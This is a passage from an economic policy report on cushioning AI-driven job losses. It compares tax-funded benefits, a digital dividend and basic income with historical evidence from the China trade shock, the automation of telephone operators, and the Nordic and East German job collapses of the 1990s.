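The plan seems harder to apply to the people most exposed to AI. A union can find jobs for electricians because it knows the firms that hire them. Few American accountants or marketing staff have a union, and one that signed them up after a wave of layoffs would have no special knowledge of where they could find work. It could still help them with paperwork. In Maine, a coalition of 160 unions used a temporary federal grant to help thousands of people apply for unemployment benefits and find housing and food assistance, according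 to the Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Benefits Administration*.

### The case for general taxation

A tax-funded system can draw on profits and consumption as well as wages. When a firm replaces staff with software and its profits rise, a corporate tax collects part of the gain, and a sales tax collects something when its shareholders spend the rest. American payroll taxes don't reach profits or dividends. The OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* notes that labour income is the main source of funding for social protection in most countries and lists labour-replacing technology among the pressures on it. The wider base is only a partial answer, because AI could eventually erode taxes on human consumption too, as Korinek warns in *Public finance in the age of AI*.

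Tax-funded benefits also cover people without a work record. A 22-year-old Australian who has left university and never had a job can claim JobSeeker on the same terms as a laid-off manager. A contribution rule would exclude graduates like this, along with freelancers who have paid nothing in. The original US Social Security Act of 1935 similarly left out about half the workforce, including farm labourers, domestic servants and the self-employed. Congress brought these groups in only from 1950 onwards. Most Black workers in 1935 did farm or domestic work.

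A tax-funded benefit usually comes with a means test, which excludes people as effectively as a contribution record does. The standard worker, with a year's savings and a spouse on a good salary, might receive nothing from the Australian system after paying tax for 20 years.

Supporters of tax funding also point out that contributions make it more expensive to employ people. If a clerk earns $60,000 and the employer owes another 20% in contributions, the clerk costs $72,000. Software that does the same work for $65,000 is then cheaper, but it would not be without the contributions. A levy on wages therefore encourages employers to replace workers with software, which is the risk the benefits are supposed to insure against.

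Total taxes on labour are high. The OECD (2026) measures them with the tax wedge, the taxes that workers and employers pay on a wage, minus any family benefits, as a share of what the worker costs the employer. For a single person on the average wage, the tax wedge rose in 24 of 38 countries in 2025 and reached 49.3% in Germany, according to Emerging Europe's *Driving a wedge*.

Unemployment insurance is a tiny part of the wedge between what employers pay and what workers take home, which consists mostly of pension contributions, health insurance and income tax. The German employer's share of unemployment insurance is $780 on a $60,000 salary, which would rarely determine whether a firm employs a clerk or uses a computer. Economists also think that workers pay most of the employer's share through lower wages, in which case labour costs hardly change. Australia's general revenue comes largely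 from income tax, much of it on wages, so switching to tax funding makes hiring cheaper only if the new money comes from sources other than taxes on wages.

### A dividend that starts small

A universal basic income is the least conditional tax-funded benefit, with no contribution record, means test or duty to look for work. Supporters like that nobody has to prove that they lost a job or why they lost it.

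Ioana Marinescu proposes a tax-funded benefit that starts small. In *Resilient by Design*, she pairs AI Adjustment Insurance, which would help people move to other jobs, with a Digital Dividend in case the jobs never come back. She explains in a podcast interview, Empiricrafting's *Ioana Marinescu on Insuring Workers*, that revenue from a very small sales tax on all digital companies would go into an investment fund, and people would receive the returns as unconditional cash. She would tax the whole digital sector because a tax on AI alone would be easier to avoid. If mass unemployment arrived, the government would raise the rate and extend the tax to the rest of the economy.

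Marinescu's main reason for starting early is political. People may agree to a common insurance policy before the shock, when nobody knows who will win or lose, but afterwards the winners will know who they are and have the money to resist. She also thinks a slight slowdown in the spread of AI could be useful, because workers find it hard to change jobs quickly and cannot easily borrow to get through the transition. The United States has a further gap to fill, since even food stamps generally require adults who can work to have a job or look for one.

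The fund would take a long time to produce a meaningful dividend. If the tax raised $100 billion a year and the money earned 4%, the fund would hold about $1.2 trillion after ten years. The annual return would be $48 billion, or roughly $140 for each American. Paying everyone $1,000 a year from returns would require a fund of $8.5 trillion. In a sudden shock, the dividend would therefore depend on new taxes that year, and the fund's main contribution would be a working payment system that already had everyone's bank details.

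Andrey Fradkin, one of two economists interviewing Marinescu, said that the country could not afford a basic income large enough to live on. Marinescu replied that those who expect AI to remove most jobs also expect it to raise productivity enormously, which would make a higher payment affordable. She is right about that extreme case, but Fradkin then described a middle one, in which AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth and displaces many people before the gains are large. After five years, an economy of about $30 trillion would be some $750 billion larger than otherwise. If the government took all the extra output, it could pay each person about $2,200 a year, far too little to live on. Seth Benzell, the other interviewer, doubted that a digital sales tax would raise much when customers can hide their location, and Marinescu accepted that somebody still had to work out the details.

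Universal payments also spread money thinly. If AI displaced McKinsey's 11 million people, they would make up about 4% of American adults, so about 96 cents of every dollar paid to adults would go to people who had not lost their jobs. A payment of $1,000 a month would give the standard worker $9,000 during nine months of unemployment, less than 26 weeks of half pay would provide. But the payment would continue in the new job, and over five years it would total $60,000, about half of the worker's total loss, before any extra tax to fund it.

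Other versions differ mainly in who gets the money. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes a candidate's plan to combine direct payments with spending on training and AI oversight. In an article from the University of Michigan's Ford School, the economist Betsey Stevenson favors directing a digital dividend to low- and middle-income people.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey many such proposals and conclude that only a basic income or "universal basic capital", a stake in productive assets for everyone, would lastingly reduce inequality once machines could do all essential work. The basic income would need to be funded by taxes on capital and rise with capital's earnings. They reason that wages would shrink to almost nothing as a share of income, and that ownership is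 far more concentrated than skill. This may well be right about an economy without jobs, but it is of little help for one in which bookkeepers need to move into other occupations.

### What "The AI Layoff Trap" shows about basic income

Supporters of basic income also argue that it would keep customers spending when firms replace their staff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas agree in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), but they show with a mathematical model that basic income would not change how many people firms replace.

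The model has N identical firms selling to the same customers. This example has seven firms and uses the proportions from one of the paper's illustrations and the standard worker's wage. Each employee costs $60,000, and AI does the same job for $18,000, saving $42,000. Some jobs are harder to automate than others, so the one-off cost of fitting AI into the firm rises steadily from zero for the first job to $60,000 for the last. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on these firms' products.

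Each layoff therefore reduces sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × $60,000, or $21,000. The seven firms share this loss equally, so the firm that made the layoff loses $3,000 and its rivals lose the other $18,000. Because the layoff also saves the firm $42,000, it keeps automating until fitting AI to the next job would cost $39,000, which happens at 65% of jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $21,000 loss and stop at 35%. Automating beyond that point reduces their total profits as well as their workers' income.

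In general terms, let s be the saving per job and ℓ the sales lost per layoff, and let k measure how fast the fitting cost rises. Then

- each firm on its own automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k
- firms acting together would automate (s − ℓ)/k
- the gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

The gap grows with the number of competitors, because each bears a smaller part of the damage. A monopolist would bear all of it, so there would be no gap. Talking to one another would not help the seven firms, since each does better by automating regardless of what the others do.

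A basic income raises sales by a fixed amount, because the employed and the displaced receive the same payment. A layoff still costs the firm $3,000 in sales and saves it $42,000. Firms are richer and workers have more to live on, but the share of jobs automated stays at 65%. The gap could widen if higher profits attracted new competitors.

Payments to displaced workers, such as unemployment benefits or wage insurance, work differently because they reduce the sales lost with each layoff. If they raise the share of lost income that workers recover from 30% to 60%, a layoff costs the firms $12,000 in total, and the automation rate they would choose together rises from 35% to 50%. The rate they actually choose also rises slightly, from 65% to 67%, because each firm loses even less from its own layoffs. The gap between the two rates shrinks from 30 percentage points to 17. In this model, generous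 benefits make automation less harmful but don't slow it down.

Slowing automation requires making firms pay when they lay people off. If each firm owed every displaced worker $10,000 in severance, the share of jobs automated would fall to about 50%. American experience rating also discourages layoffs, but only weakly, because states cap the rate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on automation, among the policies they examine, closes the gap completely.

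These results depend on strong assumptions. The model has one industry and one period, all firms are alike, wages are fixed, and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these and find that lower wages or spending by owners would narrow the gap. In the example, if owners spent half of their profits with the same firms, each firm would automate about 61% of jobs instead of 65%, still far above the 35% the firms would choose together. The gap would close only if owners spent all of their profits there, which is unlikely in one industry but more plausible across a whole economy, where profits also pay for new buildings and equipment. The model also has no central bank to cut interest rates when spending falls.

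Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a vulnerability, not a diagnosis of the present economy. They suggest looking for profits falling across an industry while its firms lay off large numbers of people.

### Would people stop working?

Some critics of basic income would object even if it were affordable. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* argues that work and contribution are essential to human dignity, and that the government should steer AI towards improving jobs and create new jobs where AI destroys them. Others worry that people who receive a basic income will work less.

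The largest recent American trial of a guaranteed income found that the payments slightly reduced work. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues (*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, 2024) gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who got $50 a month. The share in work fell by about two percentage points, and recipients worked about an hour and a quarter less each week.

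Alaska has paid nearly all its residents an annual dividend from an oil fund since 1982, typically between $1,000 and $2,000. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Damon Jones and Marinescu compared the state with a weighted combination of others and found no change in overall employment, though more people worked part-time. One likely reason this result differs from that of paying 1,000 scattered people is that payments to a whole state also raise spending in its shops, which then need staff. The Alaskan dividend is also much smaller than the payments to those 1,000 people.

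If jobs were permanently scarce, people working less would do little harm, for the same reason that longer unemployment benefits would do little. It would be a greater concern if work shifted permanently between occupations, leaving hospitals and building firms unable to fill their vacancies. A payment large enough to live on could keep some displaced office workers from taking those jobs, and neither Alaska nor the American trial paid that much.

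## Do displaced workers recover? Evidence from trade and earlier automation

Wage insurance, retraining and flexicurity all depend on displaced workers finding another decent job. Two American cases show what happens when the old jobs never come back. After 1990, imports from China eliminated factory jobs in a few regions, and from the 1920s, dial telephones replaced the operators who had connected calls by hand.

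### How Chinese imports hit particular towns

Imports from China rose from 0.6% of American spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007. They competed mainly with labour-intensive industries such as clothing, toys, furniture and luggage, many of which were clustered in smaller cities in the Southeast and Midwest. Economists had expected less-educated workers across the country to share the pressure on wages, because a furniture worker who lost a job in North Carolina would find a service job or move to Houston.

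Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, tested this by comparing 722 commuting zones, which are areas where most people both live and work. They measured how exposed each zone was as

exposure = Σ (Eᵢⱼ / Eⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ / Eᵢ), summed over all industries j

Here Eᵢⱼ is the number of people in zone i who work in industry j, Eⱼ is the industry's national workforce, Eᵢ is the zone's whole workforce, and ΔMⱼ is the rise in American imports from China in that industry. For example, a town might have 10,000 workers, 1,000 of whom make furniture. If the industry employs 100,000 people nationally and annual furniture imports grow by $1 billion, the formula assigns 1% of the increase to the town, which is $10 million, or $1,000 per worker.

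Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything, which would make the damage from imports look smaller. Autor and colleagues therefore predicted each zone's exposure from China's sales to eight other rich countries, which reflect Chinese productivity much more than American demand.

For each $1,000 of exposure, the share of working-age residents with a manufacturing job fell by 0.60 percentage points. The share with other jobs fell by 0.18 points, though that estimate is imprecise. In the example town, which has about 14,000 working-age residents, that is a loss of about 84 factory jobs and perhaps 25 others. More people became unemployed or left the labour force, and there was no significant sign that people moved away.

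The China trade shock was modest nationally, but the damage was severe because it was concentrated in few places. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) estimates the loss at 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, about a quarter of the sector's decline. The lower figure happens to match the current estimate of missing white-collar jobs.

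### How long it lasted

China's share of world manufacturing exports stopped rising quickly around 2010, so the following decade shows what happened once import competition stopped growing. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that zones exposed to this competition still had fewer manufacturing jobs, lower employment rates and lower incomes per head in 2019. About 86% of the lost manufacturing employment showed up as fewer people in work, and very little was replaced by jobs in other industries.

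Employment rates in coal regions were also still low more than 25 years after the industry's decline began in 1980. Support programmes lasting six months, or even two years, are very short by comparison.

### The places recovered, but most of the workers did not

An area's employment rate can rise because its unemployed residents find work or because new people arrive. To separate the two, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (*Places versus people*, 2025) used payroll records from 43 states to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019, including those who moved. They measured exposure slightly differently, as the growth in China's share of the market for each industry's products, weighted by the industry's share of local jobs.

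The table shows the effect of exposure one standard deviation above the average. The first three rows are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

| | Change by 2010 | Change by 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people in work (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The loss of manufacturing jobs by 2019 amounts to one manufacturing worker in seven. After 2010 the exposed zones gained jobs faster than others, mainly in health care, schools, shops and restaurants. Even so, the share of residents in work stayed lower because the population grew faster than employment. (The 2021 paper found that the population of exposed zones had shrunk slightly. The two papers agree on the lower employment rate, so that result is the safer one to rely on.)

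People who had not been in the local workforce in 2000 took most of the new jobs. Many had still been at school, and others were immigrants in their first American job. Women and graduates were overrepresented. More than 60% of the net gain in jobs was in the bottom third of the earnings scale.

Autor and colleagues suggest, but cannot prove, that ageing factory workers created the demand for nurses in declining factory towns. As these workers retired without moving away, Social Security and Medicare (the federal health insurance for people 65 and older and many disabled people) brought in money that paid for care. If so, federal transfers helped the local economy recover while the people who had lost the most grew older.

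Manufacturing workers in exposed zones were less likely to be employed than similar workers elsewhere, but most of that gap had closed by 2019. Of every 1,000 people who worked in manufacturing in an exposed zone in 2000, about 12 fewer had a local manufacturing job in 2019 than in a zone of average exposure, and about 16 fewer had a job in another zone. About 25 more worked locally outside manufacturing. In total, about three fewer were employed, compared with close to ten fewer in 2010.

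Most of the exposed workers therefore ended up with jobs, but their earnings did not recover. Those who started in the bottom or middle third of the pay scale became much less likely to reach the top third, and this was true even of middle earners who stayed in manufacturing. Those who started in the top third had nearly caught up by 2019. These figures compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones, so they leave out any harm that Chinese competition did to everybody.

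Two years of wage insurance would therefore cover only the first part of a loss that many factory workers still had almost two decades later.

Workers in exposed zones also became less likely to take a job elsewhere, the opposite of what economists had predicted. In their 2025 essay, Autor and colleagues offer possible reasons. Family ties and a lack of money may have held people back, cheaper housing and public benefits may have made staying easier, and the places where a furniture worker might have found similar work were often hurt by the same imports.

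Most of the fall in manufacturing employment (56%) came from fewer young people entering factories. Regional aid, such as subsidies for firms that invest in a declining area, would therefore have helped many newcomers along with the people who had been hurt. Payments to displaced workers, wherever they live, are better targeted.

### What the government paid out

TAA was created for these workers, but most of the public money reached exposed areas through other programmes. Autor and colleagues (2013) estimated how much annual spending per resident rose for each $1,000 of import exposure. The last column applies their estimates to the example town of 20,000 people.

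| Programme | Extra spending per resident | Extra spending in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | $18.27 | $365,000 |
| Social Security retirement pensions | $10.00 | $200,000 |
| Disability insurance | $8.40 | $168,000 |
| Income assistance, including food stamps | $7.20 | $144,000 |
| Education and training aid | $3.71 | $74,000 |
| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 | $68,000 |
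| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 | $5,000 |
| All transfers, including smaller programmes | $57.73 | $1,155,000 |

The estimates for medical benefits, unemployment benefits and TAA are imprecise, but their order of magnitude is clear. The town's additional TAA money would be a third of what one standard worker would collect from 26 weeks of unemployment benefits at half pay. TAA grew faster than any other programme, by about 14% for each $1,000 of exposure, but it started from only about $2 per American a year.

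Wage income fell by about $549 for each working-age adult, or $7.7 million in the town. All these transfers together replaced around 15% of that, and roughly a third of the money was medical care, which households could not spend on other needs. Lower taxes would have offset some of the remaining loss. Even so, the automatic stabilisers did much less for these towns than might be expected from their response to an ordinary recession.

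### Disability insurance as the shock absorber

Disability insurance pays people with a work record whose health prevents them from doing substantial work. Spending on it rose by more than 30 times as much as spending on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Autor and colleagues conclude that it implicitly insures American workers against trade shocks, although nobody intended it to.

The claims need not have been fraudulent. A 55-year-old machinist with a bad back may manage for years in a factory where people know him, then find after a layoff that no employer nearby will hire him, even though his back is no worse than before.

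Using disability insurance this way is expensive. TAA payments are temporary, whereas most people who join disability insurance stay on it until they retire or die. Under the usual benefit formula, the standard worker would receive roughly $2,300 a month. If they joined at 55 and stayed until 67, they would receive about $330,000 in total, compared with a maximum of $10,000 from TAA's wage insurance. The benefit also gives people a reason not to try working again, because they could lose it if they earned too much.

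Autor and colleagues (2021) found that transfers to exposed zones were still higher in 2019, with Social Security and Medicare accounting for most of the increase. Recipients generally qualify for these programmes by retiring or by showing that they are medically unable to work. Spending on means-tested programmes for poor households hardly rose. The American system thus cushioned the shock largely by helping people leave work, so a trigger tied to the unemployment rate would not have counted them.

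### What Trade Adjustment Assistance did

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was supposed to get these workers into new careers. Congress created it in 1962 and loosened its eligibility rules in 1974, after very few workers had qualified. Workers, their union or their employer had to petition the Department of Labor. Its investigators decided whether imports, or in later versions a move of production abroad, had contributed importantly to the layoffs. If they approved the petition, it covered the whole group of affected workers, who could train at public expense while receiving extended unemployment benefits.

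Trade Adjustment Assistance excluded people at each step. Workers got help only if somebody knew about the programme and filed a petition. A waiter whose restaurant closed because the local furniture factory had shut could not qualify. Service workers were mostly ineligible until 2009, and for years the Department of Labor rejected petitions from laid-off programmers on the grounds that software was not an "article". Eligibility would be even harder to decide for jobs lost to AI, because customs offices record imports but nobody records which tasks employers have handed to software.

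Evaluations of the training disagree. A 2012 study by the research firm Mathematica for the Department of Labor compared TAA participants with similar people who claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. Four years after losing their jobs, the participants still earned less than the comparison group. But they had spent much of that time in classrooms, and many finished their courses during the recession that began in late 2007. People who signed up for long retraining may also have had worse prospects to begin with.

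Benjamin Hyman, who later led the research on wage insurance, made a cleverer comparison in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018). Some of the department's investigators approved petitions more readily than others, and groups of workers were assigned to them almost at random. Hyman linked the petitions to earnings records and compared workers whose cases had gone to lenient and strict investigators. TAA raised the cumulative earnings of those who trained by about $50,000 over ten years, but the annual gain shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year.

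Hyman's design is the more convincing of the two because it does not compare people who chose training with people who did not. His result does not show whether the new skills went out of date or workers without training eventually caught up. For the standard worker, who earns $18,000 a year less in the new job, $50,000 would be well worth having but would make up for less than three years of the pay cut.

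Solon and Gramm argue in the opinion piece *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that past government efforts to ease such transitions did little for the affected workers and raised costs for everyone else. Hyman's finding is evidence against the first claim, at least for workers who got into TAA. A better criticism of TAA is that it admitted so few workers.

TAA then closed without a vote to abolish it, because Congress let its authorisation expire in 2021. Narrower rules took effect that year, again excluding most service workers, and from July 2022 the department could no longer certify new groups. Workers whose petitions it had already approved kept their benefits.

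### Import competition in more generous welfare states

European evidence suggests that a bigger welfare state reduces workers' losses but doesn't eliminate them. Germany lost fewer manufacturing jobs to China than the United States or Britain did, according to studies that Autor and colleagues reviewed in 2025. Strong growth in Germany's exports to China is a more likely explanation than its unemployment benefits. Workers in German industries that competed with Chinese goods still had slower earnings growth than comparable workers in other industries, as did their counterparts in Finland, which also has generous benefits.

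Denmark is the better test of flexicurity. The economist Hâle Utar followed Danish textile and clothing workers after the European Union lifted its quotas on Chinese goods. Many workers at exposed firms moved into services, as the model intends, but they still lost earnings compared with workers at textile firms that had not relied on the quotas. Their skills were a poor match for the available jobs. Displaced Danes generally lose much less than displaced Spaniards or Italians, but easy hiring and active job centres did not solve this mismatch.

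### The telephone operators

Trade closes whole factories, while automation can eliminate a single occupation and leave the employer in business. The clearest historical case is the telephone operator, one of the most common jobs for young American women in 1920. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, until AT&T, the dominant telephone company, began installing equipment that let customers dial for themselves. By 1940, this equipment served more than half of the American network.

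Most cities that switched to dial telephones did so all at once. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses the dates of these switches to compare cities that had switched with those that had not. Its main sample has 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched by 1940. After the switch, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators dropped by 50% to 80%.

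Feigenbaum and Gross followed the existing operators from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website to trace women who had married and changed their names. They compared the operators with other working women of the same age, background and neighbourhood, in cities that had switched and cities that had not. Ten years later, operators from the cities that had switched were less likely to be working, particularly if they were older. Those with jobs were about 11 percentage points more likely to have changed career, and their occupations typically paid about 5% less than otherwise expected.

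The younger women who would have followed them did better. Employment among young women in the affected cities did not fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Much of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had rarely employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as employers finding new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

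That finding is less secure than the one about existing operators. The operator jobs lost to dialling equalled about 0.7% of the young women studied, and the estimate of total employment is too imprecise to confidently rule out a fall of that size. Growth in particular occupations supports the finding, but waitressing, one of them, paid less than operating a switchboard. New jobs were slower to make up for the old ones in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression.

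In both shocks, people already in the occupation bore most of the loss, while the next generation went into other work. Benefits for displaced workers therefore matter most for people in mid-career, who have invested too much in their old job to start again easily and are too far from retirement to stop working.

### What carries over to AI

Education is the main reason to hope that office workers would recover better. When Autor and colleagues split commuting zones by their share of graduates in 2000, all the lasting employment losses were in the less educated half. In Hickory, North Carolina, 43% of working-age residents worked in manufacturing and 16% had a degree. In Raleigh, in the same state and also among the places most exposed to the trade shock, the figures were 17% and 34%. By about 2016, income per head in the better-educated zones had returned to where it would have been without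 the shock.

Much of that recovery came from people leaving. In the better-educated half, each extra percentage point of import competition reduced the working-age population by about 9% by 2019, while in the other half it had no effect. Graduates could leave because employers in other cities wanted them. Moving would help much less if AI reduced demand for accountants or programmers in every city at once, so graduates' past success is weak evidence of how they would fare then.

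A nationwide shock would also be harder to measure, because the trade studies compare exposed places with less exposed ones, and a loss that fell equally on all of them would not show up in the estimates. On the other hand, a large city that lost a tenth of its office jobs would still have hospitals, builders and universities, and might avoid the spiral of shop and supplier failures seen in factory towns.

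AI might also spread faster than earlier automation. AT&T took decades to replace its telephone operators with a technology from the 1880s (Feigenbaum and Gross 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). Each city switched abruptly, but operators could move to a city that still used switchboards, and more of the older operators moved away. A firm can give AI tools to every branch in the same week. Reorganising the work around them takes longer, which may be why Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on Danish pay after two years.

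The younger generation's good fortune may be the hardest part to repeat. Gimbel suggests in The Argument that people early in their careers may be the most resilient because they can change direction more easily. The experience of the generation after the operators supports that view, but those workers could turn to typing pools. A graduate who can't find work in accounting today may find that marketing and law have also cut back.

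The benefits that cushioned the trade shock would reach fewer of the people AI displaces. Factory workers in exposed towns were often old enough for a pension or had a condition that qualified them for disability insurance. A healthy 40-year-old accountant would have only unemployment insurance.

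## What happens when a whole economy loses jobs at once?

Chinese imports badly damaged the economies of some American towns, but most of the country kept working, and its taxes paid for pensions and medical care in those towns. When a whole economy loses jobs, benefit claims rise and tax revenue falls everywhere at once, and a government may decide that it can no longer afford the benefits its rules promise.

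Since 1990, several rich countries have lost jobs on a larger scale than most forecasts for AI. McKinsey estimates that 11 million American workers, about 7% of employment, may have to move to other work, possibly over a decade. Sweden lost 12% of its jobs in three years, Finland 17%, and East Germany more than a third. Germany lost very few in 2009 and 2020, though its output fell steeply both times. Southern Europe's job losses after 2008 were about as large as Sweden's and Finland's, and its governments cut benefits during the slump.

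### Finland and Sweden in the early 1990s

Finland and Sweden both loosened controls on lending in the 1980s. Households and firms borrowed heavily and property prices soared, until rising interest rates ended the boom and left the banks needing rescue. Finland also lost much of its trade with the Soviet Union. *Two of a Kind* (Kautto 2000), a comparison written for a Swedish government commission, puts the fall in output between 1990 and 1993 at nearly 12% in Finland and about 5% in Sweden.

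Swedish unemployment rose from 1.4% to 9% in three years, and another 5% of the labour force was in government programmes (Freeman, Swedenborg and Topel 2010, *Reforming the Welfare State*). Finnish unemployment quadrupled to almost 17% within four years (Kalela, Kiander and colleagues 2001). Finland lost 433,000 of its 2.5 million jobs and Sweden 538,000 of its 4.5 million.

In Sweden, exporters laid people off first. High interest rates then hit builders, shops and firms that sold to Swedish households. By 1993 lost tax revenue had created a budget deficit, and the state and municipalities began to cut staff. Between 1990 and 1998 the public sector accounted for about two-thirds of Sweden's net job losses, compared with 28% in Finland. Some of these public-sector losses were only reclassifications, because both countries moved some public employees into private companies. Job losses that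 began among office workers in private firms could reach nurses and teachers in the same way.

In the worst years, the benefits worked as intended. Kautto compares each country's Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, before and after taxes and benefits. Inequality in earnings and investment income rose as people lost their jobs, but inequality in disposable income hardly changed between 1991 and 1993. It began to rise only when the economies recovered, mostly because the incomes of the best-off tenth grew faster than the rest.

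The support was expensive. Sweden's public budget went from a surplus of 5% of GDP in 1989 to a deficit of 12% in 1993, and Finland's went from a surplus of 6% to a deficit of 7%. Sweden had the milder recession but the larger deficit, probably in part because its benefits were more generous. Both governments then made savings worth about 8% of GDP.

| | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit | Earnings-related benefit cut by 3% from 1992 | Replacement rate cut from 90% to 80%, then to 75%, and raised to 80% in 1998 |
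| Who qualified | Work record required for the basic allowance from 1994, with further tightening until 1997 | Rules tightened by one government and restored by the next |
| Charges on workers' pay | Unemployment contribution raised from 0.2% to 1.87% in 1994 | New social insurance charge from 1993, planned to reach 6.95% by 1998 |
| How the government saved | Almost entirely by cutting spending | About half by raising taxes |
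| When | 60% of the savings by 1995 | Mostly from late 1994 |

Much of the support survived these cuts. Ignoring the ceiling on Swedish benefits, the standard worker would have received $40,500 over nine months at the 90% rate and $33,750 at 75%. The lower amount is still more than twice what half pay for 26 weeks provides. Finland gave people without a work record a separate payment at the same rate as the basic allowance, but under stricter conditions. Sweden deliberately spared public services from cuts in the state budget, and the share of its young children in public day care rose from 57% to 73% between 1990 and 1997.

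Kautto finds that the structure of the Swedish and Finnish welfare states survived, but that young people and lone parents fell behind in both countries while pensioners gained. The median income of Swedish lone parents dropped by almost 10% between 1993 and 1997. Finland's rule on work records disadvantaged young people looking for a first job, who would also be among the first people hurt by a hiring freeze caused by AI.

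Finnish officials made the cuts early because many thought the crisis was structural. A finance ministry civil servant produced the most comprehensive list of cuts in October 1992, and the government began applying parts of it within three months. Some Finnish economists argue that cutting so early made unemployment worse. Sweden waited longer and its unemployment stayed lower, but Finland's recession was also much deeper, so the difference may not be due to the timing of the cuts.

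Sweden had spent decades building training and job-placement programmes that other countries admired, and it expanded them as unemployment rose. Freeman and colleagues had concluded in earlier research that these programmes did not seem to justify their cost, and that public works displaced private investment and production. One would expect this when several hundred thousand people finish courses in an economy with few vacancies. From 1998, people in Sweden who turned down an activation offer could lose their income support, according to a report from the Finnish innovation fund Sitra.

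Sweden and Finland recovered through exports. In the autumn of 1992 both countries stopped defending their fixed exchange rates, their currencies fell, and their exports became cheaper. Swedish output passed its 1990 level in 1995 and Finnish output in 1996, but jobs returned more slowly. In 1998 each country still had 11.4% fewer jobs than in 1990. Freeman and colleagues found that, as late as 2006, a smaller share of Swedes had work than before the crisis and spells of unemployment had become longer.

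### East Germany after 1990

East Germany is the closest example of an economy that suddenly became obsolete. In July 1990 it adopted the West German mark, which raised the value of its currency three- or fourfold overnight. Its factories produced about a third as much per hour as Western ones, and most people, including the Eastern European customers who had bought their goods for decades, didn't want them at the new prices. Two years after reunification, industrial output was 73% lower than in 1989, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online archive.

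Employment in East Germany fell from 9.8 million in early 1989 to 6.3 million at the end of 1992. *The Transformation of the East German Labour Market* (Ketzmerick, 2016) puts the fall at about 40% if government-subsidised jobs are excluded. Most of the people no longer employed did not appear in the unemployment figures, because labour market programmes had absorbed them. The table, from the European Commission's *Employment Observatory East Germany* (1995), counts them in thousands.

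| | End of 1990 | Mid-1991 | End of 1991 | Mid-1992 | End of 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-time work, as full-time jobs | 866 | 1,078 | 594 | 223 | 109 |
| Job creation schemes | 20 | 148 | 390 | 402 | 355 |
| Full-time training | 45 | 170 | 310 | 442 | 434 |
| Early retirement | 460 | 521 | 705 | 806 | 834 |
| All programmes | 1,391 | 1,917 | 1,999 | 1,873 | 1,732 |
| Registered unemployed | 642 | 843 | 1,038 | 1,123 | 1,101 |

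At the end of 1991, about two people were in programmes for every person registered as unemployed. Short-time work came first because it needed no new institutions. The workers were already on employers' payrolls, and the state paid for the hours they did not work. Training courses and job creation schemes took a year or more to set up because the East had no network of job centres or course providers to run them.

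Job creation schemes paid people to do temporary work that no private firm would have done, such as cleaning up polluted industrial sites or helping in social services. About 59% of participants later found work, and more than a quarter were still unemployed, compared with 45% of people who had taken training. These figures don't show what the programmes achieved, because nobody knows how the same people would have fared without them. The Commission's report estimates that lower benefit payments and extra taxes and contributions recouped at least 60% to 70% of the cost of job creation.

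The schemes helped men more than women. They concentrated on infrastructure and the environment, while office jobs and consumer industries, where many women had worked, disappeared. In 1994 women's unemployment rate was 21.5%, twice that of men. If AI displaces mainly clerical staff, a public works programme built around construction would have the same flaw.

Until the end of 1992, workers could take early retirement from the age of 55, and about 900,000 did. In 1993 this cost the Federal Labour Office DM 13.5 billion, more than it spent on ordinary unemployment benefits. Early retirement spared older workers a hopeless job search, but it also used up a decade's worth of retirements in about two years. When the large generation born around 1980 finished school, firms had almost no departing workers to replace. More than half a million young East Germans moved west for training or work between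 1999 and 2008. The young women who would have become telephone operators found other jobs, but young East Germans found few openings at home, partly because of the policy that had protected their parents' generation.

Short-time work had a similar hidden drawback. Ketzmerick compares farm workers with factory workers. East German farms dismissed people fast and seldom used short-time work, so farm workers had to look elsewhere at once, and many found jobs in construction, trade and local government. Three years later, their employment rate was hardly lower than other workers', though farming had lost more than three-quarters of its jobs. Many factory workers stayed on short time and waited for their plants to recover, but by 1992 the new sectors had filled most of their openings. The two groups differed in other ways, and reports conflict on what happened to short-time workers. Ketzmerick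 writes that most of them went on to long-term unemployment, whereas the Commission's report says that just under half were in full-time work a year later and only 10% to 15% were unemployed. Even so, the factory workers who waited seem to have missed their best chance to move into the new sectors.

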